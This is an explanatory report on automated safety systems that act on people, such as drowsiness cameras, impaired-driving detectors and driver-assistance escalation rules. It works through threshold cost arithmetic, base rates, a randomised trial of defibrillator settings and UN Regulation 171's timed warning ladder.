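# Automated safety systems that intervene on people: trigger thresholds, enforced rest, removal from roles, containment, and who authorises them

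## What it means for an automated system to intervene on a person

An automated safety system measures something about a person or what the person is doing, and responds when the measurement reaches a set level. Such systems run in cars, mines and ride-hailing apps, and in online services that scan what users write. Many only give a warning, such as a light, a shaking seat or a message suggesting a break. Others stop the car, lock a driver out of the app, close an account or send a report that brings police to someone's home. Only these latter actions are interventions, meaning that they limit what a person may do.

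Definitions in the field tend not to distinguish systems that warn workers from systems that stop them from acting. *Smart digital systems for improving worker safety and health* (Hess, Skoczylas and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work. It defines a monitoring system as digital technology that collects and analyses data to identify risks, prevent or reduce harm, and promote safety and health. A wristband that buzzes and a lock on a truck's ignition both fit that description, but only the lock takes away the worker's choice to carry on.

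### From a closing eye to a stopped car

A camera that detects drowsy drivers is a convenient example because each of its four stages is easy to see.

First, a camera films the driver's face, and software finds the outline of the eyes in each image and measures how far open they are. A common measure is the eye aspect ratio, the height of the eye opening relative to its width, which falls as the eyelid closes.

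A single low reading may only be a blink, so in the second stage a rule or a trained model turns the stream of readings into a score, such as the number of seconds the eyes have stayed shut. *Improving Driver Drowsiness Detection via Personalized EAR/MAR Thresholds and CNN-Based Classification* (2026) describes a system that uses both. It sets limits on the eye and mouth ratios, which it calibrates to each driver before the trip, and it classifies the images with a neural network.

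Third, the score crosses a threshold, the value at which the system acts. Euro NCAP rates new cars for safety, and its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) sets out what a car must do to earn points. Under the protocol, a driver whose eyes stay closed for one to two seconds counts as having a microsleep, for three seconds or more as asleep, and for six seconds or more as unresponsive.

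If the driver is asleep, the car must give an urgent audible or vibrating warning and a visual one, which earns half a point. An intervention earns one and a half points. For these, the car must also respond in how it drives or assists the driver, for instance by triggering its collision warning or automatic brakes at least 200 milliseconds earlier than usual and by correcting drift out of the lane more readily. If the driver is unresponsive, an emergency function must begin within five seconds of the start of the warning, slowing the car and steering it to a safe stop, or at least to below 10 km/h.

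European law goes less far. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) requires a warning for a driver whose sleepiness has reached level 8 on a nine-point scale ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake"), and manufacturers may let the driver switch the warnings off. Such a system still measures the driver, produces a score and applies a threshold. It differs only in what it does once the threshold is reached, which is the only stage that determines whether a system intervenes on a person.

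The system keeps measuring after it acts, which makes the chain a loop. Euro NCAP lets a car return to its normal sensitivity once monitoring shows that the driver is attentive again, partly to allow for false detections, but the driver may not reset it by hand. The emergency stop ends when the driver responds, which is a little odd because the same protocol lists sleep and unresponsiveness among the states that only recovery time away from driving can reverse. The protocol does not require the car to stay on the hard shoulder after a driver who fell asleep wakes up.

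### Rest, removal and containment

Enforced rest is a temporary block on an activity that ends automatically, after a set time or once the person passes a check. For example, the ride-hailing company DiDi's app takes drivers offline for 8 hours once they have spent 13 hours online without an 8-hour break, according to *Fatigue prevention feature*, its help page for drivers. Drivers lose some hours of work, but afterwards they can tap "start" again without anyone's approval.

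Removal from a role is the loss of a job, account, licence or function until someone restores it. In June 2026, a ride-hailing driver in China was permanently banned after a passenger complained that he had dozed off six times on a long night drive with the assisted-driving mode on, according to City News Service's *Ride-Hailing Driver Permanently Banned After Dozing Off Six Times*. He can return only if someone changes the decision, and until then he loses future income as well as that night's fares.

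Containment restricts where a person may go, and ranges from an order to stay away from a place to detention. Usually only someone with legal power over the person, such as a police officer or a judge, can end it. The person loses freedom of movement and much that depends on it, so a detained taxi driver, for example, also can't work.

Classifying these interventions requires knowing who can end them and what the person goes without meanwhile, as well as how long they last. Eight hours offline and eight hours in custody last equally long, but the person in custody loses far more. The loss can be quite narrow. Euro NCAP's assessment of the XPeng G9, a Chinese electric car, found that repeated warnings lock the driver out of the steering assistance. The driver can still drive the car without it.

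In 2021 the US Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, explains that no such rule exists yet because the agency knows of no system that is accurate enough. If such a system stopped a car from starting for someone who had been drinking, that would be enforced rest, since the block would end once the alcohol had left the driver's blood and the driver would keep their licence. It would not be containment, because the person could still walk home or phone for a lift.

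Classifying a block on driving as enforced rest works in a city. It fits less comfortably on a farm threatened by wildfire, where the car is the only way out and the block traps the driver. The block still meets the definition of enforced rest, but anyone who designs such a system has to consider the driver's location as well as the category.

The timing of the detection also matters. NHTSA considers preventing movement likely to work well if the car has not yet set off, but warns that stopping a moving car in its lane could have serious unintended consequences. An earlier NHTSA request for information listed a wider range of options, including warnings, slowing down, stopping on the shoulder and an ignition interlock.

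Suspending an account indefinitely is removal from a role if the account stays closed until somebody at the company decides to reopen it. This is true even if the company means the suspension as a pause and decides after two days. If the account reopens on a stated date, whatever anyone thinks of the user by then, the suspension is enforced rest, although the user may not be resting.

XPeng has run a scheme that is a borderline case. Carscoops' *Some Cars Driver Monitoring Systems Think Chinese Drivers Are Asleep* (2022) reports that owners start with 100 points and lose some whenever the car registers a lapse. At zero, they must take a safety test to get the points back. The scheme resembles a driving licence, but it counts as enforced rest because passing the test restores the points without anyone having to approve it.

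### What sets the system off

DiDi's limit is a fixed rule under which the app acts when a driver's count reaches 13 hours. This is easy to verify because the driver can see the same count on his phone, and any dispute comes down to when he went online and offline. That simplicity comes from leaving out whether he is tired, which is what matters. The count includes time he spends waiting for a passenger and takes no account of a sleepless night before the shift.

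Cameras are meant to detect whether a driver is tired now. DiDi has looked at this as well. The South China Morning Post's *Didi detects drowsy drivers with AI facial recognition* reported plans for a pilot in a few cities. Tiredness is harder to verify than a count of hours because nobody can measure it directly. The system infers it from the driver's eyelids or steering, and someone then has to check the inference against other evidence.

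The European Commission acknowledges that its drowsiness warning systems, which work mainly from steering and lane position, measure drowsiness indirectly, and that no machine can stand in for a drowsy human in the tests. Manufacturers therefore recruit people, let them get sleepy, and judge the system against the participants' own ratings of their sleepiness, collected about every five minutes. The Commission recognises that these ratings can be wrong, so a manufacturer must exclude the data from a test as probably unreliable if the participant's ratings go from 6 to 8 and back to 6. Manufacturers may instead use brainwave recordings or eyelid closure, or have at least three sleep experts rate a video.

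Eyelid measurements can also mislead. *Blinking Beyond EAR* (2025) points out that age and habitual blinking shift a person's normal eyelid readings, and that the eye aspect ratio also changes with the angle of the head and the camera. A system may also correctly detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. In a January 2024 notice, NHTSA listed telling alcohol, drowsiness and distraction apart among the unsolved problems. Still, other people can check a driver's present state while it lasts. A passenger can look at the driver, and a police officer can ask for a breath sample.

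When a system intervenes on a predicted act, the act has not happened yet and cannot be observed. A mild version of this exists in mining. The EU-OSHA case study *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health* describes a headband that reads a truck driver's brainwaves and rates alertness from 1 to 5. Its developer presents it as a tool that predicts fatigue, whereas cameras only react to it. Strictly, the headband measures the brain's present activity, and the forecast is a short inference from that. If the alarm goes off, the driver pulls over and no microsleep follows, nobody can tell whether one would have happened had the driver continued.

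This problem is much worse for predictions of violence. The forecast may reach weeks ahead, and the act depends on a choice the person has not yet made. If police detain someone because of a high score and no attack takes place, they cannot tell from that outcome whether the detention prevented an attack or the person never meant any harm. To find out how often the score is right, they would have to leave some high-scoring people alone and wait, which anyone who believes in the score will not want to do.

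### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags as dangerous or unfit. The best-known examples are drivers with small eyes. Chang Yan, a Chinese car commentator, said several brands' systems had made this mistake with him, and that one car, a Voyah Free, blew cold air in his face in winter to keep him awake, according to Yicai Global's *Driver Monitoring Systems Need to Be Optimized to Detect Small Eyes*. Under XPeng's scheme, an owner lost points because of the same error.

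A false negative occurs when the system fails to flag a person who is dangerous or unfit, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The European Commission tolerates many false negatives in drowsiness warning systems. To meet its basic pass mark, a system must catch, on average, just over 40% of the episodes in which test drivers are drowsy, and the Commission sets no figure for false alarms. This standard is defensible for a system that only beeps, but it would be a poor one for a system that takes people off the road, because each false alarm would make somebody miss a journey or lose a day's pay.

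The base rate is the share of all cases in which the danger is present. It is low for drink-driving. According to NHTSA, alcohol-impaired drivers make a small fraction of all trips in the United States. A detector in every car would therefore test sober drivers nearly all the time, and even a small error rate could produce more false positives than correct detections. This problem gets worse as the danger gets rarer, and serious violence is rarer than drink-driving.

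### Who carries it out, and who looks at it

The headband recommends an intervention and leaves a person to carry it out. If a driver stays at level 4 for two minutes, the device alerts the employer. The employer has set the critical point and applies the company's own policy, which may be to have the driver pull over. DiDi's app and the emergency function in a car perform both steps.

When a human carries out the intervention, the score does not determine what happens to the worker. A level 4 reading can lead to a coffee break or a disciplinary meeting, and workers know it. EU-OSHA records their fear as "get tired and get fired". The fear has some basis, because the case study reports that between 4% and 7% of a workforce typically account for three quarters of the risk events. An employer could use the headband equally well to send those few to a doctor, since some turn out to have untreated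 sleep apnoea, or to quietly get rid of them. The people interviewed for the study argue against any punitive use, and the developer urges its clients to rule it out in writing.

A system that carries out interventions itself needs authorisation beforehand. Authorisation is the decision that an intervention may take effect, and it comes either from a person judging the individual case or from a rule fixed in advance. When a driver's eyes have been closed for six seconds on a motorway, only a rule is fast enough. DiDi had far more time but still chose a rule. The company set a single 13-hour limit for all drivers, and no one considers the individual case before the app takes a driver offline. An ignition interlock for a convicted drunk driver combines the two, because someone first decides that this driver must have the device, and a fixed limit then determines whether the car will start each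 time.

In a review, someone with the power to reverse the intervention examines it afterwards, whereas an override stops or reverses it while it is still under way. A review's value depends on how much of the loss it can undo. A reviewer can reopen an account or restore XPeng points in a minute, but cannot give back the shift to the driver whom the app wrongly sent home for eight hours, because it is over by the time anyone reads the complaint.

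## How the trigger point is chosen

A later review cannot restore a lost shift, so most of the protection against mistakes has to come earlier, when someone sets the threshold. Unless the measurement improves, a lower threshold catches more dangerous people but also more safe ones, and a higher threshold does the opposite. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple rule for where to set it.

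### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the harm done by acting on someone who is safe, such as a lost journey, and L the loss avoided by acting on someone who is not, such as a crash.

If the system acts, there is a probability of 1 − p that the person was safe, so acting wrongly costs (1 − p) × C on average. If the system holds back, there is a probability of p that the danger was real, so holding back costs p × L on average. Acting is the better choice when holding back would cost more:

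p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + L) > C, and dividing by C + L gives the threshold:

**p > C / (C + L)**

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L, so neither has to be expressed in money. Suppose the intervention is a ten-minute stop for a driver who may be falling asleep, and a crash would be nine times as bad as a needless stop. With C = 1 and L = 9, the system should stop the driver whenever p is above the threshold of 0.1. At p = 0.2, the expected harm is 0.8 if the system stops him and 1.8 if it lets him drive on.

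The ratio reverses if a company is considering closing a worker's account over a suspected minor lapse, and closing it wrongly would be nine times as bad as overlooking the lapse. With C = 9 and L = 1, the threshold is 9/10. At the same probability of 0.2, the average harm is 7.2 from closing the account and 0.2 from leaving it open.

A harsher step therefore needs stronger evidence. If L stays at 9 while C rises from 1 to 9 and then to 81, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. A harsher step may also prevent more harm, which raises L and lowers the threshold, but the threshold stays the same only if L grows in proportion to C.

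Often L grows much more slowly, because a mild step has already prevented most of the harm. Suppose a warning places a burden of 0.1 on a safe driver and averts 6 of the 9 units of loss, while a lockout places a burden of 5 and averts all 9. Compared with doing nothing, the lockout has a threshold of 5/14, or about 0.36. But the alternative is the warning, and compared with that the lockout adds 4.9 to the burden and only 3 to the loss avoided, so its threshold is 4.9/7.9, or about 0.62. Using the lower threshold would trigger the lockout too early.

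The rule requires a probability, but most systems produce something else, such as an eyelid ratio, an alertness level from 1 to 5 or a count of hours. To convert a reading into a probability, designers must measure how often people with that reading were in danger. The result applies only to people like those they studied. A level 4 on an alertness scale might mean danger one time in three among truckers at four in the morning, but one time in three hundred among commuters at noon.

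### A rare danger and 227 billion trips

Roughly one driving trip in 1,800 in the United States has an alcohol-impaired driver, based on two estimates cited in NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress on cars that detect impaired drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, estimated 227 billion driving trips a year from a 2022 survey. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, estimated 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. The ratio is approximate because the years differ and an episode may not be exactly one trip.

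If every car had a detector that was right 99.9% of the time for both impaired and sober drivers, the detectors would miss about 127,000 of the 127 million impaired trips each year. They would also wrongly block about 227 million of the roughly 226.9 billion sober trips. Only about 36% of the year's roughly 354 million blocks would be correct. A sober person who drove twice a day would be blocked about once every sixteen months.

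NHTSA warns that 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both blocked sober drivers and missed impaired ones. The report gives no calculation for that range. It would fit if drivers made a tenth or less of their trips in cars with the device, but if every car had a detector, the two cited estimates would give a figure several times higher.

A single accuracy figure is close to useless for a rare danger. About 99.94% of trips have no impaired driver, so a device that never blocked anyone would be right more often than a detector with 99.9% accuracy. A buyer or regulator therefore needs separate error rates for sober and impaired drivers.

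Under the cost rule, a detector may be worth using even if it is wrong in nearly two blocks out of three. NHTSA puts the social cost of deaths from alcohol-impaired driving at about $165 billion for 2023. Dividing that by 127 million episodes gives about $1,300 per impaired trip, a crude value for L. With p at 0.36, the benefit of blocking exceeds its cost on average as long as a false block costs the sober driver less than about $730. The table gives the same calculation for a worse detector and a better one.

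| Accuracy for sober and impaired drivers alike | Sober trips blocked a year | Share of blocks that are correct | Blocking pays if a false block costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 5% | about $70 |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 36% | about $730 |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 85% | about $7,300 |

Most trips to the shops are worth less than $730 to the person making them, though catching a flight or getting to hospital may be worth far more. The value of L is also uncertain. Leaving out injuries makes it too low, while assuming that a blocked drunk driver stays at home instead of borrowing another car makes it too high. If the CDC's estimate missed half of all impaired trips, the share of correct blocks at 99.9% would rise to about 53%, but the number of sober people stranded would hardly change.

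Carmakers have used the bottom row of the table to argue against acting soon. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their US trade association, told regulators in 2024 that even one false positive in 10,000 trips could keep thousands of unimpaired drivers off the road each day, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. With a device in every car, the figure would be about 62,000 a day. Yet this is a good detector under the cost rule, because blocking is worthwhile unless a false block costs more than $7,000. A large number of errors is a poor argument against the device unless it is compared with the harm the device prevents.

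More of the errors would occur near the legal limit, a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre, where NHTSA calls the present error rate "unacceptably high". A driver at 0.07 may look much like one at 0.09, but neither looks much like a driver at 0.30. Eichelberger, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Is in-vehicle technology better than humans at identifying alcohol impairment*, therefore focused on levels near the limit. They compared the accuracy of a camera that measured drivers' eyes with that of police officers. Each of the 36 adults in the study drove a simulator sober and at four breath alcohol levels between 0.055 and 0.100, on either side of the limit.

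One way to avoid these errors is to raise the measurement threshold. A car that blocked driving only at a blood alcohol level of 0.15 or higher would rarely stop someone who had drunk a glass of wine with dinner. It would still have stopped the driver who killed five members of the Abbas family in Kentucky in 2019, whose level was almost four times the limit. But it would also allow everyone between 0.08 and 0.15 to drive.

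Another way is to test only people who are more likely to be over the limit. Courts do this when they order breath-operated ignition interlocks for convicted drunk drivers, and NHTSA regards the devices as proven in that group. If one in fifty attempted starts in those cars came from a driver over the limit, about 95% of the blocks by the same 99.9% detector would be correct, because the courts would have selected a group with a higher base rate.

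### Where the American mandate stands

Congress asked for a device to detect impaired driving in every new passenger car, where the base rate of impairment is low. Under Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, the device may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both, but it must work passively, meaning the driver does nothing to operate it. The final rule was due in November 2024, with a possible extension of up to three years.

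The technology is behind schedule too. Since 2008 NHTSA has worked with a coalition of carmakers on breath and touch sensors, and some states run test vehicles with a version that the driver has to breathe into. No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is at or above 0.08. The agency knows of no technology whose makers claim close to 99.9% accuracy, and its report gives no date for a rule. In 2026 NHTSA was still seeking approval for research on the dashboard warning light that would go with such a system.

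Researchers outside the agency agree that the work is unfinished. Naomi Dunn of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute called the hope of having the technology in cars by 2027 "optimistic at best" in WSLS's *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles* (2026). Even the law's supporters expect no decision before 2027, and carmakers would then have another two to three years to install the devices, according to FOX 21's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*

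Congress may stop the project. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off its funding. But that June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to add an amendment that would prevent implementation of Section 24220 while keeping money for research on driver safety, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Transportation, Housing, and Urban Development Appropriations Act* (2026). The committee vote does not change the law, and Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) noted that the bill still had to go to the rules committee. In late October *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), an opinion column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, noted that the agency had not yet formally proposed a rule.

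### Reading twice

A manufacturer that cannot build a better sensor can have the car take a second reading before it acts. The effect is easiest to follow in odds. Before any reading, the odds that a driver is impaired are about 1 to 1,786. A positive result from the 99.9% detector is 999 times as likely for an impaired driver as for a sober one, so it multiplies the odds by 999. The odds are then 999 to 1,786, which is the 36% probability calculated earlier.

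If a second positive reading is independent of the first, it multiplies the odds that the driver is impaired by 999 again, to about 559 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. Across the country, requiring two positive readings would cut blocked sober trips from 227 million to about 227,000. It would also roughly double the number of impaired trips that get through, from 127,000 to 254,000, because an impaired driver would need to pass only one of the two readings.

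Two readings are independent if an error on the first does not make an error on the second more likely. Two readings of one person by one sensor are rarely independent, because whatever caused the first error is usually still there. A camera that misclassifies small eyes as closed will do so again ten seconds later. An air sensor that cannot separate the driver's breath from the passengers' will keep registering a sober driver as drunk for as long as her drunk friends are in the car.

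Suppose half of the false readings come from lasting causes like these and half from chance. The second reading removes almost all the chance errors but none of the lasting ones, so the number of blocked sober trips falls only to about 113 million. A designer who assumed that errors in the two readings were independent would have predicted 227,000.

A second reading helps if it goes wrong for different reasons than the first. Congress allowed one such combination, a breath sensor with a camera. Alcohol on passengers' breath can mislead the sensor and the shape of a driver's eyes can mislead the camera, but neither problem affects both devices. Even then, the errors can coincide. A sober woman driving her drunk friends home at two in the morning is probably tired, and the camera may mistake her drooping eyelids for a sign of drinking while the breath sensor detects her friends' alcohol.

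Waiting between readings can also help, since some causes of error are brief, such as a sneeze or low sun that makes the driver squint. But waiting adds risk if the danger is real. Half a minute adds little while the car is parked. On a motorway at 110 km/h, a car whose driver is asleep travels more than 90 metres in three seconds, and stopping it there is also dangerous.

### A randomised test of threshold and delay

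Medical researchers have tested how long a device should wait before acting on a person. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and, when it beats dangerously fast, sends rapid small pulses or a strong shock to restore a normal rhythm. It treats patients rather than restricting them, so it is not an intervention in the sense used here, but it acts within seconds and nobody approves the shock at the time. A fast but harmless rhythm can also trigger it, and a shock is painful.

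For a long time, doctors preferred to set implantable defibrillators to act early. According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, they believed that a low heart-rate threshold and a short delay before treatment were necessary to prevent sudden death, and they accepted the extra inappropriate shocks that resulted.

Arthur Moss and colleagues put this belief to the test in a trial called MADIT-RIT, which they published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients, all of whom had received an ICD as a precaution, to one of three settings:

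- Under conventional settings, the device waited 2.5 seconds before treating a heart rate of 170 to 199 beats per minute, and 1 second at 200 or more.
- In the high-rate group, the device treated nothing below 200 beats per minute and waited 2.5 seconds at or above that rate.
- In the delayed group, the device waited 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats per minute, 12 seconds at 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds at 250 or more.

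The high-rate group was therefore a test of a higher threshold, and the delayed group was mainly a test of a longer wait. The main outcome was a patient's first inappropriate treatment, by either pulses or a shock. Over an average of 1.4 years, first inappropriate treatments occurred in the high-rate group at about a fifth of the conventional group's rate (hazard ratio 0.21), and in the delayed group at about a quarter of that rate (0.24).

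The death rate was lower in both groups than under conventional settings, although anyone who held the older belief would have expected more deaths in return. It was 55% lower in the high-rate group (95% confidence interval: 15% to 76% lower) and 44% lower in the delayed group (95% confidence interval: 70% lower to 2% higher). Chance could account for the difference in the delayed group, since the interval includes no change.

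The reduction in false alarms is better established than the reduction in deaths. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) called the results "hypothesis generating" and recommended further study. Few patients died during the short follow-up, so the confidence intervals for mortality are wide. Trial investigators Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues acknowledged in a later analysis, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, that the cause of the lower mortality was still not fully understood. Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, paid for the trial.

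An accurate detector can still act too often if its designers overestimate the benefit of acting. Under the new settings, treatments that doctors judged appropriate also became rarer, and patients did no worse. The American College of Cardiology took this to suggest that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop without treatment. In those cases the device had detected the rhythm correctly, but L was close to zero because the patient would have recovered anyway. The small pulses may also have done harm, which would mean that C was higher than doctors had assumed.

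*AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, quotes an editorial by Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic, who advised doctors to favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy" over speed and accepted that some important arrhythmias would go undetected as a result. Later evidence has mostly supported him on false alarms. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* cites several randomised trials in which higher trigger rates and longer waits reduced inappropriate treatment, and *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* considers it reasonable to rely on either of the new MADIT-RIT settings. Even so, many patients carry devices that doctors programmed before those trials, and these devices keep their thresholds until someone changes them.

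Waiting longer worked in this trial because many of the fast rhythms, harmless or not, ended within the minute. A driver asleep on a motorway may not have a minute, so not every safety system should wait longer. The trial's method carries over to other systems better than its result does. Moss and colleagues left some high readings alone and counted what happened. A police force convinced of its violence score would find this hard to do, but without doing it the force can only guess at L.

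### Who picks C and L

Doctors could settle much of the argument over implantable cardioverter-defibrillators (ICDs) by counting outcomes, because the same patient bears the harm of both a needless shock and a missed arrhythmia. In most systems that act on drivers, workers and users, a false positive harms one person and a false negative harms someone else, and no trial can settle how to weigh one person's harm against another's.

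The $1,300 figure for an impaired trip rests on a judgement of this kind. NHTSA values each road death prevented at about $14.1 million, but its report gives no corresponding value for the harm to a nurse whose car won't start before a night shift. Much of the dispute in Congress is about these two quantities. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost her sister's family in the Kentucky crash, measures delay in "number of lives lost", according to The Independent. Thomas Massie, the Kentucky congressman who led the attempt to cut the funding, imagines a mother whose car shuts itself down after she swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet. Abbas Taylor is concerned with L and Massie with C, although he is also complaining about crude measurement, which a better sensor could address.

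Anyone who sets a threshold also sets a ratio between the harm of a wrongful intervention (C) and the harm of a missed danger (L), even if they never write it down. A system that acts at a probability t treats C as t/(1 − t) times L. For example, a company that closes accounts at a probability of 0.2 is treating one missed danger as four times as bad as one wrongful closure. If its managers would be embarrassed to defend that ratio in public, the threshold is wrong by their own standards.

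The company that sets the threshold also tends to focus on harm to itself. A ride-hailing firm loses little when its app wrongly takes a driver offline, since another driver can collect the fare, but a crash by an exhausted driver brings lawsuits and bad press. If the firm considers only its own interests, it will probably set the threshold lower than its drivers would. A carmaker has the opposite incentive, because stranded customers complain to the dealer, while the people a drunk customer might kill mostly have no connection to the firm.

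Outsiders can seldom check for this bias. DiDi publishes its 13-hour limit, which is easy to do with a fixed count of hours. When the trigger is a score from a trained model, the vendor or its client often sets the threshold privately and can change it without the people affected noticing. Some changes do become public, as when OpenAI changed the point at which it refers users to the police. Vendors have a fair reason for some secrecy, because a person who knows the exact threshold can stay just below it. That doesn't justify withholding the two error rates or the ratio of costs, because publishing them wouldn't help anyone evade the system.

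NHTSA will have less room for secrecy if it ever writes its rule, because American law requires a vehicle safety standard to be specific enough for a manufacturer to know with certainty whether a car will pass the test. The agency has not yet made a "final determination" of how accurate a detector must be. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, plans to count features against impaired driving towards its top safety award by 2030, so a company that installs a detector to win the award could choose the threshold before any federal rule exists.

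## How interventions escalate, and how they end

Once a threshold is met, most systems follow an escalation ladder, an ordered series of steps from a warning to the most severe intervention. The designer has to choose what triggers the next step, how long the system waits before taking it, how long past events count against a person, and what conditions allow the person to return.

### What triggers the next step

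Some systems escalate because the danger is severe. Garmin Autoland, which can land a small aircraft without the pilots' help, activated in service for the first time on 20 December 2025. A King Air turboprop had suddenly lost cabin pressure, and Autoland took over once the cabin altitude passed the safe limit, without waiting for a sign that the pilots had passed out, according to the aviation magazine AIN (2026). The pilots had put on their oxygen masks and were conscious, but they left Autoland engaged and it landed the aircraft in Colorado.

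Other systems escalate when the person fails to respond. This takes longer, but the lack of response is further evidence that the person is incapacitated. Suppose one in ten of the drivers a camera flags is incapacitated and the rest are looking at their phones. If every incapacitated driver ignores a series of warnings, and only one in a hundred of the others does, then about 92% of the drivers who ignore them are incapacitated. The warnings act as a second test, which fails for different reasons than the camera does.

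A ladder can also count repetitions, as XPeng's points scheme does. The result then depends heavily on how long each event stays on the record. For example, a camera might give a driver who is never tired one false alert every 50 hours on average, at random, and the company might suspend drivers at the third alert. If alerts never expire, that driver is suspended after an average of 150 hours, or about 19 eight-hour shifts. If the count resets after every shift, three false alerts occur in the same shift only about once in 1,650 shifts.

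If the count resets after each shift, a driver who dozes off once every night will never reach three alerts. False alerts are also seldom purely random. They recur for the same people, such as drivers with small eyes, who may reach three in a single shift without dozing off.

### Eighteen seconds on the motorway

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets out a complete sequence of escalating interventions, with a time limit at nearly every step. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the body that writes vehicle rules for many countries. The regulation covers driver control assistance systems, which both steer the car and control its speed while the driver stays responsible and must keep watching the road.

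The system must monitor the driver's hands and eyes separately. The table gives the latest moment each step may begin at speeds above 10 km/h under the original version of the regulation.

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request to look back or take hold | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
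| Alert to take over the steering, or steering and speed | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Start of the controlled stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

These are maximum times. A manufacturer may act sooner, begin at a higher step or skip one. At 110 km/h, a car covers about 550 metres in the 18 seconds before the stop has to begin. Euro NCAP's ladder for a driver with closed eyes is shorter, which makes sense because closed eyes are stronger evidence of trouble than a turned head.

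While a warning is active, the car may not begin a lane change or any other manoeuvre. This restriction applies before any are placed on the driver.

Later warnings are also harder to cancel. The driver can clear the first requests by looking at the road or putting a hand on the wheel, but to clear the alert at 13 seconds he has to take control without assistance. A driver whose eyes the camera misreads can therefore clear this alert by steering, even if the camera doesn't detect that he is already looking ahead. He can also switch the assistance off at any time.

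If the driver still does nothing, the car brings itself to a stop. After this happens more than once in a drive, or earlier if the manufacturer chooses, the car must keep the assistance off until the end of the "start/run cycle", which normally means until the driver switches the car off. This lockout is a mild form of enforced rest, because the driver can still drive by hand. Even a driver who has twice failed to respond to every warning can end the lockout by restarting the car at a service area.

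Whether this lockout makes anyone safer depends on why the driver failed to respond. It is a reasonable deterrent for someone who was watching a film, but it leaves someone who keeps falling asleep to steer without the system that twice stopped the car. The regulation requires manufacturers to look for signs such as drowsiness when a driver has made no input for a long time, but its minimum rule for the lockout is the same for both drivers.

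Escalation also never starts for a driver who stares at the road while thinking about something else. UNECE concedes that present systems cannot directly detect this. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, makes it a central objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), because newer versions of the regulation rely more on monitoring the driver's eyes. The first series of amendments, binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), makes it possible to skip hands-on requests, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). The rules that ETSC criticises let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while the car overtakes without asking them first.

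There is little public evidence that the time limits are right. In January 2026 China's representative on the responsible working party asked whether anything showed that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). That may be true of the amendments, but it doesn't answer the question. The minutes mention no trial comparing a five-second limit with a shorter or longer one, of the kind Moss and colleagues used to compare delays for heart devices.

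The text is also still changing. Delegates adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026 and are due to vote in November on a supplement to the original version. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the lockout paragraph among the many that the supplement would change.

### Warnings with nothing above them

The European Union also requires cars to warn drowsy and distracted drivers, whether or not they are using driver assistance. If the driver ignores the warning, neither rule requires the car to slow down, stop or refuse to go on. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) revised the distraction-warning requirements for special-purpose vehicles and those built in small series.

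If a driver nods off with the assistance on, the car must therefore eventually stop, but with it off the law requires only a warning. Some manufacturers add an emergency stop in that case to earn Euro NCAP points.

There are reasons for this difference. A car that is already steering and braking can stop itself safely, which a basic car may not be able to do. UNECE also expects that drivers will supervise a system less as it improves and they come to trust it, so the assistance creates part of the danger it guards against. The drowsiness detector only has to meet a standard that is adequate for triggering a beep, which would be a poor basis for stopping cars on motorways.

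The required drowsiness warning system has only one level of response, so it treats a driver who has ignored four warnings in an hour the same as one who has just had a first warning, even though the driver who ignored four is probably in more danger. A manufacturer could use that history without stopping the car, for instance by alerting a fleet manager or preventing the car from restarting after the next break.

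### Waiting until the last moment

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Unlike systems that escalate in steps, it is designed to hold off until it must act to prevent a crash.

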